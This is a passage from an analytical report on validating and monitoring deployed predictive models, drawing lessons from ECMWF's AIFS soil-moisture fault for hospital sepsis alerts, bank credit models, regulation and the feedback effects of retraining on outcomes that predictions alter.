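Cycle 49r1 was therefore already running when ECMWF released AIFS Single 1.0. The new model and the new analyses had both been tested, but the published tests of the model contained little or no data from the new cycle. The model had been fine-tuned on analyses up to 2022. Moldovan and colleagues scored the revised AIFS on 2023, and ECMWF's scorecards for version 1.0 covered 2024, when the new cycle ran only in the last weeks. ECMWF had run version 0.2.1 live for the preceding year, but that version did not use soil moisture, so the experience did not help either.

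ECMWF corrected the problem by making an emergency fix to the soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 and retraining AIFS with a hundredth of the previous weight on soil moisture. Because training uses squared errors, a soil moisture error now has to be ten times as large to count as much as before. According to ECMWF, the retrained version 1.1 went live on 31 July 2025. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS*, which lists the versions of both models, gives 27 August, as do Moldovan and colleagues. The list also gives 27 August for the first AIFS ENS, which had gone live on 1 July, so 31 July is more likely to be right for version 1.1. If so, version 1.0 was in use for 156 days, and the fault can have lasted no longer than that in operation.

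ECMWF's notice about version 1.1 gives the date of the fault's discovery only as "earlier this year" and does not mention who found it. The issues list describes a spotty appearance on maps of accumulated rain, which suggests that someone saw the fault by eye. The usual scores would have been a poor way to find it. ECMWF judged versions 1.0 and 1.1 equivalent in skill and bias, although only one of them produced the false rain. A few bad points among more than 500,000 hardly change a global average, and a check against weather stations catches them only if there is a station at one of those points.

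### Checking the inputs

ECMWF was caught by surprise even though it supplied the soil moisture to its own model. Users elsewhere had even less chance to prepare, because ECMWF did not tell them about the emergency fix of 14 May until July, when it apologised for the delay. A correction changes the input as much as a fault does, so anyone who had adjusted a model to the faulty soil moisture in spring would have had to adjust it again. Suppliers should announce corrections as well as upgrades, in advance if possible, and provide sample data from before and after.

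Weather services already monitor the observations that go into an analysis. Data assimilation compares each measurement with a short forecast, so a failing instrument shows up as a growing average difference from that forecast. ECMWF's website for forecast users has a section for events in the observation data. This monitoring protects the analysis against bad measurements, but it is much less likely to catch a software change that alters the analysis while the measurements stay the same.

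The learned model's inputs therefore need their own checks. A simple one compares the current average of each input with the training data for the same region and time of year:

z = (current average − training average) / year-to-year standard deviation

This would catch a large fault but could easily miss a change like the one in 2025. Suppose a region's average soil moisture, the fraction of the soil's volume that is water, varies by 0.02 from year to year, and new software lowers the reported value by 0.01. Then z is only −0.5, which looks like a slightly dry year. If the supplier runs the old and new software on the same dates, the weather is the same in both runs, so the difference of 0.01 shows up every day.

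An operator can also test how a change in one input affects the forecast by running two forecasts from the same date that differ only in that input, for example one with the old soil moisture and one with the new. If rain appears in only one of them at the first step, the change in soil moisture caused the difference. AIFS runs in minutes, so a service could repeat this test for every input on dozens of dates before an upgrade.

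Another check needs no observations. AIFS forecasts both rain and cloud cover, so a program can count the places where it predicts more than 1 mm of rain a day from a nearly clear sky. A sudden rise in that count would probably have revealed the false rain within days, including at places without a weather station.

Each new input also gives upstream changes another way to affect the forecast. Version 2 of AIFS ENS takes in soil moisture, which version 1 did not, and ten wave quantities. It still forecasts humidity at 50 hPa (about 20 km up) but no longer uses it as an input. The Canadian developer who moved GraphCast to another analysis had most trouble with water vapour at such heights. Removing an unreliable input may reduce accuracy, but it is the surest protection against changes in that input.

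### Forecasters and the approval of AICON

The German weather service relied more on its forecasters. According to Göcke and colleagues, the forecasting department verified AICON extensively in its daily work during roughly six months of technical operation, from September 2025 to the start of March 2026, while the developers reviewed the model intensively.

Forecasters are likely to notice faults that don't show up on a scorecard. Someone who knows eastern England would question daily rain in the Fens under high pressure, even if the average score for Europe was excellent. Forecasters also learn how a model tends to behave before they have to rely on it in a storm. AICON takes soil moisture as input too, so a change in DWD's soil analysis could affect it in the same way.

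DWD's six-month trial of AICON was much longer than the working month ECMWF gave AIFS 2, but AICON was a new kind of system for DWD, while ECMWF was replacing a model its users already knew. AIFS had run four times a day as an experiment for 16 months before its first operational release. DWD's trial covered autumn and winter but not summer, when thunderstorms are most common in Germany.

### What an operator needs

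Every model version needs an identifier that is also stored in its output. ECMWF stores the operational forecasts of all versions under one label, so a researcher who downloads AIFS Single forecasts for 2025 and 2026 gets a mixture of versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2. A number inside each file distinguishes them: 3 for version 1.0, 4 for version 1.1 and 5 for version 2. This number is more reliable than a list of release dates, which can be wrong, as the entry for version 1.1 probably is.

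An operator should also keep the forecasts themselves. ECMWF warns that users who run AIFS Single 1.0 cannot exactly reproduce an official forecast, because graphics processors do not always give identical results. The operator should also keep records of a version's known faults after replacing it. ECMWF greys out old entries on its issues list but keeps them for people who study archived forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), it updated the lists for the IFS and both AIFS models at the time of the May release.

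The old version has to remain available, together with the input it was built for. If AIFS 2 had failed on 13 May, going back to version 1.1 would have meant running it on the new analyses, which made its temperature forecasts worse, unless ECMWF had also kept the old IFS running or returned to it. In 2025, ECMWF could have gone back from version 1.0 to version 0.2.1, which had no soil moisture input and so could not have produced the scattered false showers. But users would have lost some accuracy and the new cloud, solar radiation and wind products. ECMWF kept version 1.0 in service until the corrected model was ready. That was probably the right choice for false showers, but it might not be for a fault in storm forecasts.

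Acceptance criteria should be written down before anyone sees the scorecard. They should set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy for each important quantity and region, the minimum number of days of testing on the inputs the model will receive in operation, and the physical checks it must pass. Without them, developers who have spent a year on a new version will tend to explain away its poor results.

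Finally, one named person or committee must have the authority to release a version and withdraw it. ECMWF supports AIFS around the clock, so staff can respond to a fault at any hour. Whoever is on duty at night needs to know in advance whether they may switch back to the old version themselves and whom to tell.

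## What medicine and banking can copy

Many hospitals use statistical models to warn staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Banks use such models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already recommend or require several of the procedures that weather services use. How well the procedures work depends mostly on how many confirmed outcomes a hospital or bank collects, and how soon.

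### A weak sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The alert's sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients it flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

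*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a 2021 validation in JAMA Internal Medicine in which Epic's sepsis alert identified 33 per cent of admitted patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity). Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

Epic's own studies at three sites had reported much better results, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical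 Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

These studies lack an earlier baseline from the same hospitals, so they do not show drift. The model may have been this weak from its first day. The studies still show the value of testing by people other than the supplier. In 2022 Epic released a second version that dealt with earlier criticisms and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version on every measure at every site. Yet in August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

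### Testing on later years and in other hospitals

Test data can leak even more easily for a sepsis model than for a weather model. Epic's model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores. If a developer set aside a random tenth of the scores for testing, the training data would include other scores from practically every patient in the test. The test therefore has to use later admissions, and no patient should appear in both the training and test data.

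Testing a model on data from a later period than its training data can reveal a loss of accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 and applied to admissions from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its results in the earlier period implied. The extra miss lowers sensitivity by about 9 percentage points, or roughly one point a year if the loss was gradual.

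The later patients may have been harder to assess. To separate the two explanations, the researchers also trained versions on 2008 to 2016 and on 2017 to 2019 and tested them on the same recent patients, much like the grid of cutoffs and test years for weather models. They also tried adding 1,500 recent admissions without diagnoses to the training data. This version missed about as many cases as an ordinary one trained on data up to 2016, so the recent records helped little without diagnoses.

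A hospital model also needs testing in hospitals that played no part in its development. A global weather model is trained on data from every region, but Epic's first model passed tests at three sites and then did poorly elsewhere. Local fine-tuning may solve this problem, though the evidence is incomplete. All four health systems in the 2026 study had fine-tuned the new model, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have done without fine-tuning.

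Current practice often meets neither test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients.

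Official guidance for large US banks includes testing models on later years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, lists "out-of-time testing" among the ways to check a model during development. It replaced SR 11-7, in force since 2011, on 17 April 2026.

A bank has to leave a longer gap between training and test data than a weather service does. Suppose that in October 2026 a bank tests a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months. The bank has to wait a year after granting a loan to check the prediction, so the latest full year of loans it can test on runs from October 2024 to September 2025. To imitate real use, the model may train only on loans whose outcomes the bank knew when that year began, which means loans granted up to September 2023. The test loans therefore start a year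 after the last training loan.

### Keeping the old model as a reference

Hospitals can keep running the previous version of a model as a fixed reference for the new one. At all four sites in the 2026 study, the first Epic model kept scoring patients in the background after the second took over the alerts. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the first model's positive predictive value was between 7 and 14 per cent, and the second's was between 13 and 26 per cent. Both models scored the same patients, so an easier mix of patients cannot explain the gain.

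A reference does less to speed up detection in a hospital than in a weather service. An alert either catches a sepsis case or misses it. If each of two models catches 80 per cent of cases, the variance of each result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With a correlation r between their results, the variance of the difference is

Var(a − b) = 2 · 0.16 · (1 − r)

This is smaller than 0.16 only if r is above 0.5. In the weather example r was 0.875, but two sepsis models of different design probably agree less often. The reference model still helps staff interpret a change. If both models miss more cases after a hospital opens a cancer ward, the new patients are probably harder to assess, and the live model may be working as well as before.

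The first Epic model would be a poor reference because it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its scores change when doctors prescribe differently. SOFA, a standard score of organ function, would also be a poor choice, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis when doctors suspected an infection and the SOFA score had risen by at least two points. Testing SOFA against that definition would be circular, like scoring the IFS against an analysis that contains its own short forecast. An older checklist based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells would be more independent.

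Running two versions side by side pays off most when a hospital decides whether to switch. Suppose the old version catches 70 per cent of cases and the new one 80 per cent, with 15 per cent of cases caught only by the new version and 5 per cent only by the old. At the 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed is

n = (1.96 · √0.20 + 0.84 · √(0.20 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 154

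A hospital that instead compared the period before the switch with the period after would need about 293 cases in each, or 586 in total. At 20 cases a month, the parallel run would take about eight months, and the before-and-after comparison would take more than two years.

Wong and colleagues compared the versions only after the switch, when the new version's alerts may already have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated. Running the new version silently before the switch, as ECMWF does with a release candidate, would be better. Silencing both versions would have given the cleanest comparison, but the study sites depended on the alerts for patient care.

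Banks gain more from keeping an old scorecard unchanged for comparison, because a recession raises defaults among most kinds of borrower at once, and the old and new scorecards will probably both underestimate those defaults. The bank can compare the scorecards only on loans it granted.

### How long one hospital has to wait

Suppose a hospital's alert catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases, and a change in patients or laboratory practice lowers this to 70 per cent. At the same significance level and power, the number of confirmed cases needed to detect the fall is

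n = (1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2) + 0.84 · √(0.7 · 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

Only patients who turn out to have sepsis count towards this number. A hospital with 20 confirmed cases a month would need about seven months to reach it, and in that time the weakened alert would miss about 14 patients it would previously have caught. In the weather example, seven months with a reference forecast were enough to detect a shift of 0.1 K, which few forecast users would notice.

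A smaller loss, such as a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, takes far longer to detect, at about 527 cases or more than two years. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original 80 per cent exactly. If the hospital estimated it from its first 240 cases, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so part of an apparent fall may come from a lucky first year. The CUSUM charts used to detect slow drift in other fields would also work here, with the same delay.

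Large health systems could collect 137 sepsis cases much faster. The table estimates how long each would take, based on the number of cases Wong and colleagues counted there.

| Health system | Sepsis cases | Study period | Time to 137 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory Healthcare, six hospitals | 1,880 | 2 months | 4 days |
| University of Michigan | 1,345 | 4 months | 12 days |
| MetroHealth | 1,850 | 12.5 months | 29 days |
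| Oregon Health & Science University | 2,326 | 17.5 months | 31 days |

The advantage disappears for particular groups of patients. Michigan recorded 137 sepsis cases among Black patients in its four months, just enough for the test, but only 45 among Hispanic patients and 32 among Asian patients. It would need about a year of data for the Hispanic group and 17 months for the Asian group. Oregon, with 53 cases among Black patients in almost a year and a half, would need nearly four years.

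Wong and colleagues compared the model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departure from this pattern. For the smaller groups, the result rules out only large differences.

### Checking inputs before outcomes arrive

Hospitals can detect some kinds of shift without confirmed diagnoses. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9 per cent) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21 per cent). Staff had 43 per cent more alerts to deal with, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

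A simple chart would have shown the change early. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.0 per cent, with a week-to-week standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. It reached 10.6 per cent in the second week of the outbreak, more than three standard deviations above the average, and 15 per cent in the third. Eight weeks is a short baseline, and a single hospital would see more random variation than 24 hospitals combined, but the rise in the third week was large enough to notice without refined statistics.

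Hospitals had fewer patients in total, and those who remained may have been sicker, so the rise does not prove that the alerts had become less accurate. Checks on a model's inputs or outputs can show staff when to investigate, but not whether accuracy has fallen, so someone has to review a sample of flagged patients by hand.

*Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review published in 2024, mentions in passing that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients. This report is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about why the alert failed. Switching off an alert is sensible if staff can rely on their own judgement instead. The hospitals in the 2026 study were no longer willing to do without one, so they would need a tested older version to fall back on.

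Missing inputs need their own chart. The second Epic model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis patients at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. If a laboratory slowed down, the alert would miss more patients, but the model's measured accuracy would stay the same because the calculation would exclude them. A hospital can count each day how many new patients have a result within their first hour.

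The paired test that would have exposed the soil moisture fault in AIFS also works in a hospital. When a laboratory replaces an analyser, it can measure the same blood samples on the old and new machines, and the hospital can run its sepsis alert on both sets of results. Any difference in the scores then comes from the machines. The test takes days and requires no sepsis cases.

Lenders have a standard input check, the population stability index. If aᵢ is the share of current applicants in score band i, and bᵢ the share in the training data,

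PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Many lenders treat an index value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The Covid-19 figures of 9 and 21 per cent give an index of 0.12 when patients are split into two bands, those with an alert and those without. That rule of thumb would class the change as moderate, although the share of flagged patients more than doubled. More bands would probably give a higher value, but it is better for a service to set its alarm level from its own baseline than from a general rule.

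### Changes agreed in advance

Medicine has one procedure that weather services could copy. A maker of AI-enabled medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and how they are likely to affect the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker does not need a new submission for each change it covers. The FDA first issued the guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

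A device maker with an accepted plan has to choose its validation method before it sees the results. The evidence that this leads to better devices is indirect, because the guidance is recent and the Epic model improved through a new design and local fine-tuning, not a written plan.

The limits in a plan have to fit the number of test cases. Suppose a hospital plans to retrain its sepsis model every January, test it on the latest six months and reject any version whose sensitivity falls by more than two percentage points. With 20 sepsis cases a month, the test would contain 120 cases, and a sensitivity of 80 per cent would have a standard error of 3.7 points. The new version would often pass or fail by chance. The hospital could run both versions on the same cases, use a longer test period or accept a wider limit.

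The FDA has gone less far on monitoring after release. In a request for comment, it asked companies and hospitals which measures they use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond to a decline. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

The European Union has written both parts into its AI Act. Article 72 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Some of the data may come from the hospitals or banks that use the system. Banks already subject to EU rules on internal governance can build this monitoring into their existing systems if doing so gives equivalent protection.

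The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the supplier specified in advance do not count as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such a system as one that adapts automatically, which would include Aurora with the daily corrections that researchers tested on it. If developers instead retrain a frozen model once a year, the supplier would have to judge whether each version may affect compliance or serves a new purpose, since the recital gives either as a reason for a new assessment.

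None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and postponed them.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

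The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. If the Commission keeps to its deadline, lenders will get the template three months before their duties start. The law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a type and model of system gets a grace period if the supplier has lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the start date. The scope of that grace period will depend largely on whether a retrained version still counts as the same model.

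### Back-testing and independent validation in banks

Banks compare a model's past predictions with what happened, which they call back-testing. The revised US guidance treats this as one form of "outcomes analysis", alongside continuous monitoring. When errors persist beyond the limits a bank has set, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning that experts who are independent enough to stay objective examine a model and have enough influence to get it changed. Each bank can decide how to organise this work.

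The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, whose code and data the bank may never see. Hospitals could not fully inspect Epic's first sepsis model either, but outsiders could still score its output against their own patients. In Europe the check is weaker, because the supplier of a credit-scoring system assesses it before release without an outside body.

The US guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on such models. The regulators also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 examination guidance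 on credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

A bank can have plenty of outcomes and still detect a decline slowly. Suppose it grants 10,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 2.0 per cent will default within a year, but the true rate has risen to 2.4 per cent. If loans defaulted independently, the bank would need about 10,150 of them to detect the difference, or roughly one month's lending. But a recession affects many borrowers at once. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two loans granted in the same month, N loans carry as much information as

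N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.001, the 10,000 loans are worth only about 910, and no number of loans in one month could be worth more than 1,000. The bank would need about 11 months of lending, and then another year for the last loans to show their outcome. This assumes that the months are independent of each other, which is optimistic.

### What transfers, and when to pool

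| Procedure | Hospitals | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on later years | Transfers, with some hospitals also held out | Transfers, with a gap as long as the outcome takes |
| Frozen reference | Transfers at lower power | Transfers, and helps to separate the economy from the model |
| Scoring by subgroup | Needs pooling for small groups | Needs pooling for small groups at small lenders |
| Parallel running | Transfers at lower power, over months | Transfers, but the results arrive a year or more later |
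| Written change plan | Transfers, and is more formal than in weather | Transfers as internal policy |
| Input checks | Transfer unchanged | Transfer unchanged |

Even a small hospital can adopt input checks and written plans at once, because they don't require confirmed outcomes. Comparing accuracy requires enough cases, and many hospitals can get those in time only by combining results with other sites.

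Hospitals can pool results without exchanging patient records. In the 2026 study, each site ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. A supplier could ask every hospital each month for the number of confirmed sepsis cases and how many of them the alert caught. The EU requires suppliers to do the monitoring, and they are well placed to collect these numbers because they have customers at many sites.

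The hospitals would still have to choose their own thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If they all used one threshold, the pooled sensitivity would change whenever the mix of hospitals changed, even if the model's accuracy at each one stayed the same. It is safer to measure each hospital against its own baseline and then combine the changes.

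Pooling works best for a fault that affects every site. If ten hospitals use the same model, each has 20 cases a month, and a software update lowers the model's sensitivity from 80 to 70 per cent at all of them, they can collect the 137 cases needed to confirm the drop in about three weeks. The intensive-care study suggests a slower loss of about one point a year, which would reach five points in five years. The ten hospitals could confirm that five-point loss from less than three months of cases, while a single hospital would need more than two years.

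If the fault affects only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled sensitivity falls from 80 to 79 per cent. Detecting that would take about 12,700 cases, or more than five years. The fault would show up in the affected hospital's own figures in seven months, and might be found within days by checking its laboratory inputs. A network therefore has to keep each hospital's figures as well as the total.

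## Where the comparison with weather fails

Pooling gives hospitals more cases, but those cases are still less informative than weather outcomes. A forecast does not change whether a storm arrives, while a doctor who responds to a sepsis alert may prevent the sepsis it predicted. Other fields lack the observable, agreed outcomes that weather forecasters take for granted. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and two qualified people can disagree about whether a chatbot gave a good answer.

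### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*. Weather is a level-one system, in which predictions do not affect the outcome. The oil market is a level-two system, because a widely reported forecast that the price will rise by $20 next week leads people to buy immediately, which changes the price. Intensive care is also mostly level two, since doctors consult a model to change what happens to the patient.

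Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem in mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples z, each consisting of an input x and an outcome y, come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

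PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, for example the squared error. For a weather model, D(θ) barely depends on θ, so a test on archived weather is a fair guide to how the model will perform in daily use. But a hospital that tests a new alert on old records is using data recorded under the old alert, or under no alert.

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital's wards, and 100 of them would deteriorate under the usual care. An alert flags 400 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80 per cent. Doctors treat 160 of the flagged patients because of the alert, which prevents 40 deteriorations. The hospital then records 60 deteriorations, 40 of them in flagged patients. The alert's sensitivity appears to be 67 per cent, although it flagged 80 per cent of the patients who would have deteriorated without it. Its positive predictive value appears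 to have fallen from 20 to 10 per cent.

If s is the true sensitivity and e the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents,

apparent sensitivity = s · (1 − e) / (1 − s · e)

| Share of flagged cases prevented | Deteriorations recorded | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 100 | 80 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 92 | 78 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 80 | 75 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 67 per cent |
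| 75 per cent | 40 | 50 per cent |

The alert's score gets worse as the alert does more good. If staff rarely act on it, or the treatment rarely works, the score is distorted by only a few points and ordinary monitoring is still usable.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced the same effect in a simulation with a published model that uses electronic health records. They relabelled some of the flagged but untreated patients as treated and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUROC fell considerably as the shares of treated patients and changed outcomes rose, although the predictions stayed the same. In a further simulation, raising the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points made the observed sensitivity about 40 per cent too low and the positive predictive value about 65 per cent too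 low.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent. The model predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct. After retraining on such records, the model predicts 0 per cent for the next similar patient, even if ECMO has meanwhile improved enough to save them.

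According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can stay accurate after its release and still cause harm, and if it becomes worse at ranking patients by risk, that may be a sign that it helps. A hospital therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether an alert benefits its patients.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

When the hospital in the example retrains its alert, the new records cover 400 patients with worrying signs, of whom only 40 deteriorated. The retrained model therefore estimates the risk for such patients at 10 per cent instead of 20. If staff receive alerts only above 15 per cent, the alerts stop, doctors return to the usual care, and 80 of the next 400 such patients deteriorate. The next version, trained on those records, brings the alerts back. If every version trains only on the latest records, the hospital could alternate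 indefinitely between having alerts and not having them, and prevent 40 deteriorations only in every second period.

The estimate of 10 per cent was correct as long as the old alert stayed on. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), a new score gives wrong estimates when it replaces one that already drives treatment, because its training data include the old score's effect on patients, and that effect ends when the old score is replaced.

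Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can approach a performatively stable model, one that would not change if the developer retrained it on the data it had helped to produce. The proof requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, and data that do not react too strongly to small changes in the parameters. The hospital example breaks the condition on the data, because moving the predicted risk from 14 to 16 per cent changes the care of 400 patients.

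A newer result does not need this condition. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any algorithm that learns continuously reaches stability, no matter how the data respond to its predictions, if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the hospital example, no single predicted risk is stable, so only a mixture of model versions over time could be.

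Stability is a modest goal. The ECMO prediction of 0 per cent is stable, because patients who never receive the treatment keep dying. A stable model also need not have the lowest prediction error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, predicting a higher probability makes the outcome more likely. If both of the example's parameters are 0.2, the stable model predicts 75 per cent for one group, and the outcome occurs 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83 per cent, and the outcome occurs 77 per cent of the time. Exaggerating the prediction reduces the error because it makes the outcome more certain, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict. If the outcome were loan default, and higher predictions caused defaults by raising interest rates, a bank that cared only about prediction error would have a reason to push risky borrowers into default.

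*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated retraining with 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two US health systems, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90 per cent, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 per cent specificity (the share of unaffected patients it leaves unflagged) after a single retraining, so it raised more false alarms.

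Models also interfered with each other. A mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent specificity when it was developed after the hospital had begun using a kidney-injury model. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. Weather services can run a learned model and a physics-based model side by side without this problem.

These losses come from simulations. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model. They found no updating method that worked in every setting and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use.

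In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) studied a model that had been in clinical use and suggests removing, before retraining, outcomes that treatment may have altered. Whether this helps depends on whom the doctors treat. Suppose that in the example 60 of the 160 additional treated patients were among the 80 who would have deteriorated, so that the treatment saved two thirds of those 60. Without the treated patients, the records contain 240 flagged patients, of whom 20 (8 per cent) deteriorated. That is further from the true 20 per cent than the uncorrected 10 per cent, because the doctors had chosen the sickest patients to treat.

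Retraining works better when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a test, on past records from the University of California, San Francisco, of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model's AUROC dropped to 0.59 at the start of the pandemic, and retraining after every ten observations raised it to 0.63. Doctors never saw the predictions, so they could not have affected the data used to retrain the model. Retraining helped, but the model was still poor, and the test does not show that the same method would work on a live alert.

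### Recovering the outcomes that treatment prevented

A hospital can try to calculate how many deteriorations its alert prevented. Ansari and colleagues estimate sensitivity as

1 − (share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert) / (share who deteriorated + share whom the alert saved)

In the example, this gives 1 − 0.020 / (0.060 + 0.040) = 80 per cent, which is the true value. The share saved is the rise in the treatment rate times the average effect of treatment, here 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04.

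The 0.25 is difficult to obtain because it has to come from a separate study. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless. The correction is still useful if the estimate is somewhat wrong. If the hospital assumed half the true effect, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75 per cent, and if it assumed double, 86 per cent.

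The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences care only through its alerts. Epic's sepsis model scores patients repeatedly, so it doesn't meet the first assumption. Under the same assumptions, the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay well) needs no correction. A hospital could track it directly, unless staff become less vigilant when no alert appears.

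Randomised withholding avoids these assumptions. The hospital computes the score for every patient but hides the alert for a random few, who then receive the care they would have had without it. In the earlier calculation for one hospital, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 70 per cent takes 137 cases. If the alert still worked as before, it would have flagged 110 of those patients and treatment would have prevented deterioration in half of them, so the check would lead to about 55 avoidable deteriorations.

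Few ethics committees would let a hospital withhold the alert at random once staff rely on it, and Ansari and colleagues raise the same objection. Withholding it is easier to justify before adoption, when nobody knows whether the alert helps. A hospital that introduces an alert ward by ward for practical reasons could choose the order at random with little extra effort.

The withheld group can also supply clean data for retraining. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) gives two algorithms for choosing its size, since a larger group improves the next model but leaves more patients without the current one. The method still requires either more detailed data on patients after treatment or simplifying assumptions such as the absence of drift, so it is poorly suited to a hospital whose patients are changing. The paper strongly recommends planning the updating strategy before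 the model goes into use.

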